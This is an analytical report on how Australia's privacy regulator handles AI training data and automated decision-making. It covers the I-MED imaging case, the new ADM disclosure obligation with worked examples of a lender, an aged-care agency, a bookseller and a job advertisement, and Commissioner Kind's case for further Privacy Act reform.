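The OAIC's most detailed look at AI training since the guide concerned I-MED, Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network. In September 2024, media reports alleged that I-MED had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai, then a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, to train a diagnostic model. Kind began preliminary inquiries the next day to decide whether to investigate. According to the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, the company had shared fewer than 30 million patient studies, each a complete imaging session, and a similar number of diagnostic reports between April 2020 and January 2022. It had not told the patients or asked for their consent. I-MED argued that it didn't have to, because it had de-identified the data.

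I-MED had separated the data from its main records and scanned it with text recognition software. It replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with coded values, a technique called hashing, and shifted dates at random. It grouped unusual values into large categories and blacked out text in or near the edges of the images. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from re-identifying patients or passing the data on, and required it to store the data securely and report any personal information it received by mistake. Annalise.ai reported a very small number of such mistakes, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. OAIC staff found no identifiable personal information in the samples they reviewed.

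Kind closed the inquiries in July 2025, though she can still investigate. She concluded that the risk of re-identification was low enough for the data to fall outside the Act and called the case an example of good privacy planning. I-MED Radiology welcomed her report in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*. In its *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai*, the OAIC stressed that it had not opened an investigation or compelled the companies to produce documents, and that the outcome was not an endorsement.

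The I-MED case is useful mainly to organisations that can share data with one recipient under a strict contract. It offers little to developers who scrape the open web or publish datasets. The OAIC treats de-identifying health information as a secondary use, but it did not explain how I-MED's de-identification satisfied APP 6. I-MED also told patients nothing about the project, although the OAIC's best practice would have included asking whether the community would accept it.

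### Can large-scale training comply?

The web is full of people's remarks about their own and others' health, politics and religion, and no developer can ask them all for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the OAIC does not prohibit scraping and acknowledges that many of its conditions may be hard to meet. The consent rule for sensitive information leaves much less room for judgement than the fairness and accuracy rules, so a company bound by the Act would probably break it with any broad, unfiltered crawl. The OAIC recommends avoiding risky sites, filtering the data and deleting what gets through. These steps make compliance realistic for a small, carefully chosen dataset, but for a crawl of billions of pages they would reduce the breach and probably not eliminate it.

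More Australian businesses face the problem that Read and colleagues raise, which is that they fine-tune open models such as Llama or Mistral and cannot check what data the original developers used. The OAIC does not say in its guide whether it is enough for their own fine-tuning data to comply. Downloading a model does not obviously amount to collecting its whole training dataset, but the case for collection is stronger if a prompt can make the model repeat personal information from that dataset. Read and colleagues suggest concentrating on high-risk uses and on scraped or third-party data. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not replace consent where the Act requires it.

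The guide leaves out some of the hardest duties, such as letting people see and correct their information (APPs 12 and 13). These duties still apply, and the OAIC advises developers to record where their data came from so that they can respond to requests. But correcting a trained model is much harder than correcting a record in a dataset.

In September 2025, privacy regulators from around the world went somewhat further in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which the OAIC submitted. They called for safeguards against extracting personal data from models, and for rights to request deletion and object to use where the law provides them. They also agreed to coordinate enforcement on generative AI. The resolution is not law, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

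Coordination would help most against foreign developers. In October 2021 the OAIC ordered Clearview, an American company, to stop unlawfully collecting Australians' images. According to OAIC briefing notes, Clearview's chief executive told the tribunal more than a year later that the company was still collecting images from servers in Australia. Clearview later said it had stopped and had blocked Australian servers, then withdrew its challenge before the tribunal resolved the conflicting accounts. In August 2024 Kind decided not to spend more resources on the company, though she called its practices "troubling" and said the drive to build generative AI was making them more common.

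The OAIC's settlement with Meta shows that it can get results from a foreign company with a large Australian business. Meta agreed to a $50 million payment programme, without admitting liability, to settle a case about Facebook users' data and the Cambridge Analytica affair. Kind called the outcome "groundbreaking" in the OAIC's *Landmark settlement of $50m from Meta for Australian users*. But the process was slow. The OAIC had sued in March 2020 over conduct from 2014 and 2015.

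The OAIC has so far done more to explain the law on AI training than to enforce it. Its list of determinations for 2025, compiled that November, includes none on AI training. According to the same OAIC notes, some Australian Facebook users had received notices about AI training on their data. Meta told the OAIC that the notices resulted from a technical fault and concerned its activities in other countries. The OAIC's prepared answer to questions about an investigation was that it does not comment on ongoing investigations.

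In 2026 Kind applied some of the same rules to businesses that were not training models. She found that the rental platform 2Apply had collected unnecessary information from prospective tenants by unfair means (Hamilton and Lee, 2026, *OAIC finds RentTech platform 2Apply interfered with individuals’ privacy*). She also investigated whether Property Lovers was continuing its earlier scraping through an AI-powered property search tool, but closed the case because the tool's data described properties rather than people (OAIC, *Report of Commissioner-initiated investigation into Property Lovers and fastproperty.ai*).

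## Disclosing automated decisions, and Kind's case for changing the Privacy Act

A few weeks after the OAIC published its two guides, Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which created a duty to disclose automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, an APP entity whose software makes important decisions about people, or plays a large part in them, has to say so in its privacy policy. The OAIC calls this the automated decision-making (ADM) obligation. It covers much more than AI, but it requires only a general description in the policy, which many people never open.

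### What the obligation covers

The new rules are APPs 1.7 to 1.9. The OAIC broke them into three criteria in an issues paper that it published in May to gather views before writing guidance, *Automated-Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). An organisation has to make the disclosure only if it meets all three:

1. It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
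2. It is reasonable to expect the decision to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that individual to do its part.

The privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information such programs use, what kinds of decisions they make on their own, and what kinds they contribute to substantially and directly.

Almost any software counts as a computer program, so the first criterion depends on what the software contributes. Its work is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor for the person deciding, and "directly" related if it has a direct connection with the decision. In the OAIC's Microsoft Excel examples, a formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, so that staff can decide whom to help first, meets both tests. A formula that works out someone's age from a date of birth may be directly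 related to a decision, but it isn't substantially related.

The Act gives examples of decisions that may affect someone's rights or interests: those about statutory benefits, contractual rights and access to significant services. A decision can count whether it helps or harms the person, and so can a refusal or failure to decide. The OAIC says an effect may be significant for a child or a vulnerable person even if it would not be for others.

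The duty to disclose falls on the organisation that arranged for the program, even if another organisation built or runs it. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants has to disclose it, but a company that only hosts such software for others does not. Employers can also "arrange for" a chatbot by letting managers use it to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions, and many will not know which managers do this. However, the Act's exemption for staff records may exclude some private employers' promotion decisions from the duty.

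The duty to disclose automated decisions applies to decisions made from 10 December onwards, even if the organisation collected the information earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*.

### A lender's disclosure

Suppose a lender's software scores everyone who applies for a personal loan, and a loan officer then approves or refuses each application. The software uses personal information, and being able to borrow is significant for most applicants. The lender's only real argument against disclosure is that the officer makes the decision. That argument works if officers give the score little weight, but if they nearly always follow it, the score is probably a key factor and the lender has to disclose its use of the software.

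Its privacy policy could say:

> We use a computer program to help us decide whether to offer you a personal loan, how much to lend and at what interest rate. The program calculates a score from your income, employment, expenses, debts and credit history. A loan officer considers this score before making the decision.

The last sentence is optional, because the lender has to list fully automated decisions only if it makes any. But if the lender includes the sentence, it must be true. If the software rejected everyone below a cut-off score before an officer saw the application, the lender would have to list those refusals as decisions the program makes alone.

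The lender does not have to publish the formula or the weight of each item. The explanatory memorandum, the government's official notes on the bill, excludes commercially confidential information about ADM systems. The OAIC would like policies to go further than the list in APP 1.8. Its issues paper said disclosures should let people request more information and be framed so that people can challenge the decision. The lender could do this by adding a contact address and offering to have a second officer review any refusal. That would be good practice, but APPs 1.7 to 1.9 do not require a second review.

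### Three hard cases

The OAIC applied the criteria to three fictional cases in the issues paper and asked for comments. It announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), ten weeks before the obligation's start date.

In the first case, an agency decides which elderly people can get aged-care support. Its staff use a generative AI chatbot to summarise each applicant's profile and recommend whether the person is eligible, but a human always makes the final decision. Judging by HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the guidance is fairly clear that human approval does not take a system outside the obligation if its recommendations substantially influence the outcome. Relevant factors include how much the decision-maker relies on the output, whether she can override it, and how closely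 the organisation has built the system into its process. The agency should therefore disclose the recommendations.

The summaries are harder to classify. HopgoodGanim Lawyers say that summarising a document will not generally trigger the disclosure obligation unless the summary is used to make or substantially inform a significant decision. An official who reads only the summary relies on what the chatbot included, so the agency should probably disclose that use too. If the official also reads the whole file, the summary may be only a convenience.

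In the second case, an online bookseller charges Marco $100 for a book because he lives in a wealthy postcode, while his friend in a country town pays $35. Marco is a freelance artist and can't afford it. The OAIC asked how large a price difference would have to be to count as significant, suggesting 5 or 20 per cent. HopgoodGanim's account of the covered decisions focuses on the product instead, referring to systems that set different prices for "significant goods or services". On that approach, the bookseller probably owes Marco no disclosure, even though he pays nearly three times as much as his friend, while a health insurer might owe one for a much smaller difference. This approach is easier to apply than a percentage, but businesses still have to work out which goods are significant.

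The third case is the least settled. An engineering firm advertises graduate jobs on a website that shows the advertisement mainly to men, because most of the firm's engineers are men. Rafqa, a female graduate, never sees it. The OAIC asked whether this was a "decision". There is a good argument that it was, since APP 1.9 includes failing to make a decision and the explanatory memorandum says targeted advertising can have a significant effect if it limits access to jobs. However, HopgoodGanim's recruitment examples are software that shortlists applicants, assesses staff, or recommends promotions and pay rises, and none involves someone who never had the chance to apply.

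It is also unclear whether the firm or the website "arranged for" the program to choose the audience. Disclosing it would be safer for both. Even if they do, Rafqa has no reason to read the privacy policy of a firm whose advertisement she never saw. If she does find out, a discrimination complaint to the Australian Human Rights Commission would help her more.

Sinha (2026) reported in *Australian businesses seek clarity on scope of obligations in ADM guidance* that businesses had pressed the OAIC to take a risk-based approach, warning that a broad reading could bring in a wide range of technologies. But DECA (2026), a digital economy industry group, supported a broad test that would cover any automation with a "material influence" on a decision, including simple rules-based systems. The guidance seems to partly satisfy both sides, since it covers almost every kind of software but leaves out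 routine uses that do not shape a significant decision.

In *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked for criteria setting out when automated systems must not make decisions. The organisation would rule out automated decisions in complex cases, for people who cannot understand an explanation of the process, and where a decision would remove support or income essential to someone's health. The OAIC could not impose such a ban by interpreting a duty of disclosure, so Parliament would have to legislate for it.

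### What the obligation leaves out

The federal obligation does not require an organisation to tell a particular person that software has assessed her, or to explain the result if she asks. Nor does it give her a right to contest the decision. The OAIC calls the federal obligation "less onerous" than the rule that Western Australia introduced on 1 July 2026. Bodies covered by the state's privacy Act, mostly public ones, must notify people when they use ADM to make significant decisions about them. They must also explain on request how they use it, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

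If a state housing agency in Perth uses software to assess an application, the applicant can ask for a human to step in, but if a bank in the same city uses software to refuse her a loan, the ADM obligation only requires the bank to disclose this kind of decision in its privacy policy. Other rules fill some of the gap. For example, people can seek review of many federal government decisions, and the insurance industry's code lets customers ask for the information an insurer relied on. The disclosure may at least alert people that these options are worth trying.

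Public opinion supports a stronger requirement. In OAIC research, 89 per cent of Australians said they should have the right to know when ADM that could affect them uses their personal information, and 86 per cent said government should report publicly on technology that informs its decisions. A right to know *when* this happens sounds much closer to Western Australia's individual notice than to a general statement on a website.

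The OAIC also has evidence that the public can currently find out little about agencies' use of ADM. In October 2025, it reviewed what 23 federal agencies with legal authority to use ADM had published about it. Four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed using it. Another two (9 per cent) were probably using it, judging by outside sources, but had not said so. The OAIC could not identify the remaining 17 (74 per cent) as users.

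The 17 agencies may not be hiding anything, because an agency can have the power to automate decisions and never use it, but outsiders can't tell. The OAIC carried out this review under freedom of information law, and recommended that every authorised agency publish whether or not it uses ADM. But under the new privacy obligation, an agency or company with nothing to disclose can leave its policy unchanged, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is breaking the law.

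Kind discussed disclosing automated decisions in a blog post of 8 December, *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (2026). "Invisible" is a fair description, and many of these decisions will probably remain invisible to the people they affect unless those people look for them.

### The sweep of privacy policies and the first notices

The 2024 Act also made a poor privacy policy riskier to publish. The OAIC can now use an infringement notice to demand payment without going to court, or a compliance notice to specify what the organisation must fix. A policy that lacks required content can bring penalties of up to $66,000, even without a data breach, complaint or harm (Neely 2026, *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*). Parliament made the ADM disclosures subject to these smaller penalties. A large bank could easily afford such a penalty but might be concerned about the publicity.

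The OAIC began its first sweep of privacy policies in January 2026, covering about 60 businesses and other bodies. It focused on sectors that collect information in person, such as pharmacies, licensed venues, car rental companies and rental property agencies. Crotty (2026) reports in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* that the OAIC chose organisations by size and location, and paid particular attention to high-profile and high-risk ones, including some with earlier data breaches. In a May speech published by the OAIC (2026), Kind said that a "significant proportion" had failed to comply in some respect. One common fault was a poor explanation of what information the business collected in person.

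The OAIC issued the first notices on 3 December, and there is no sign that any of them concerned AI. They could not have enforced the ADM obligation because it had not yet taken effect.

Enforcing that obligation will be harder than finding a missing contact address. OAIC staff can see that a policy does not mention ADM, but they can't tell from the policy whether the company uses it. To find out, they will have to rely on complaints or media reports, or ask the company. Neely says a company's board needs the same inventory of software to decide that the obligation does not apply as it does to comply, and that many organisations cannot yet produce one. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) advises organisations to include other companies' products in that inventory, which matters because a supplier can add AI features to software they already use.

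Notices are less suited to disputes about whether a company could lawfully train a model on personal information, because those disputes depend on purpose and expectations. In her May speech, Kind said investigations into AI training were continuing and would probably lead to determinations or other action later in 2026.

### Kind's case for further reform

The reform Kind has supported most clearly is a "fair and reasonable" test. An organisation would have to show that its handling of personal information was objectively fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so consent or a long privacy notice would no longer be enough. In her May speech, Kind argued that fairness necessarily includes agency, choice and control, and that people need these protections more as AI makes choices harder to see.

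She pointed out that 93 per cent of people in the OAIC's 2026 survey thought it was not fair and reasonable for organisations to use personal information to train AI models and products such as chatbots. This is strong evidence of what people want, but it cannot settle whether a particular use is fair and reasonable in law. Under the government's draft, a regulator would also have to consider how sensitive the information is, the risk of harm and whether the use is proportionate, according to Ford in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*. Training a cancer-detection tool on well-protected scans could therefore pass the legal test, even if most survey respondents would expect it to fail.

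Kind also wants stronger rules on complaints. She cited a new British law that requires organisations to acknowledge privacy complaints within 30 days and investigate them without undue delay. She said she had urged those responsible for Australia's reforms to take a similar approach. As evidence, she said 64 per cent of Australians had been concerned about an organisation's handling of their information in the past year, but about half had not raised their concern. Of those who did complain, only 9 per cent said the organisation had resolved the matter to their satisfaction. An applicant who suspects that software wrongly rejected her would benefit from such a rule, even without a special right to contest automated decisions.

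Kind did not argue in the speech for that right or for ending the small business exemption, though this does not mean she opposes either. The lack of that right and the exemption both affect the ADM obligation. For example, a recruitment agency below the $3 million threshold can generally rank job applicants with software and publish nothing about it.

Her sharpest disagreement has been with the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. Kind says the commission's 2025 interim report proposed replacing the APPs, including their consent requirements, with a defence for organisations that acted in the best interests of people's privacy. This would appeal to businesses because they could defend their results without having to follow each prescribed step. Kind replied that a doctor might then use AI to transcribe a consultation without asking or even telling the patient,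 if the doctor could show that this was in the patient's best interests.

She thought the defence would be unworkable at best, because organisations could hardly prove that they had served people's interests without giving them basic controls, and few would risk trying. At worst, if organisations did use it, it could lead to less spending on privacy and many more data breaches. The first objection seems stronger, because a company would learn whether it had judged people's interests correctly only when the regulator or a court examined its conduct, which would make it hard to plan.

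The commission dropped the idea in its December 2025 final report and supported a fair and reasonable test, but disagreed with the government about how to build the test into the Act. Kind welcomed the change.

The government put its own version of the fair and reasonable test in a draft bill that it may still change, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026). *The Next Wave of Australian Privacy Reform* (Fiddian, Klimt and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 40 proposals in the bill. The largest would replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a framework based on that test, according to A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026). The OAIC would then have to rewrite much of both AI guides, which rely heavily on APPs 3 and 6.

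The draft would also create a right to have large digital platforms erase personal information. No heading in its schedules on data handling, security, access and erasure mentions automated decisions, so the ADM obligation would probably still require only a general description of them.

The Children's Online Privacy Code gives Kind an earlier opportunity. The 2024 Act required the OAIC to develop and register it by 10 December 2026, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*. Under the draft Kind described in May, online services could collect only the information strictly necessary to provide the service to a child, unless the child chose otherwise, and would have to act on deletion requests within 30 days. She hopes companies will find that services designed this way are better and still make money, which would strengthen the case for similar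 protections for adults. She presented this as a hypothesis, and compliance with the code won't prove it because companies will have no choice. If some of them voluntarily offered adults the same terms, that would be good evidence.
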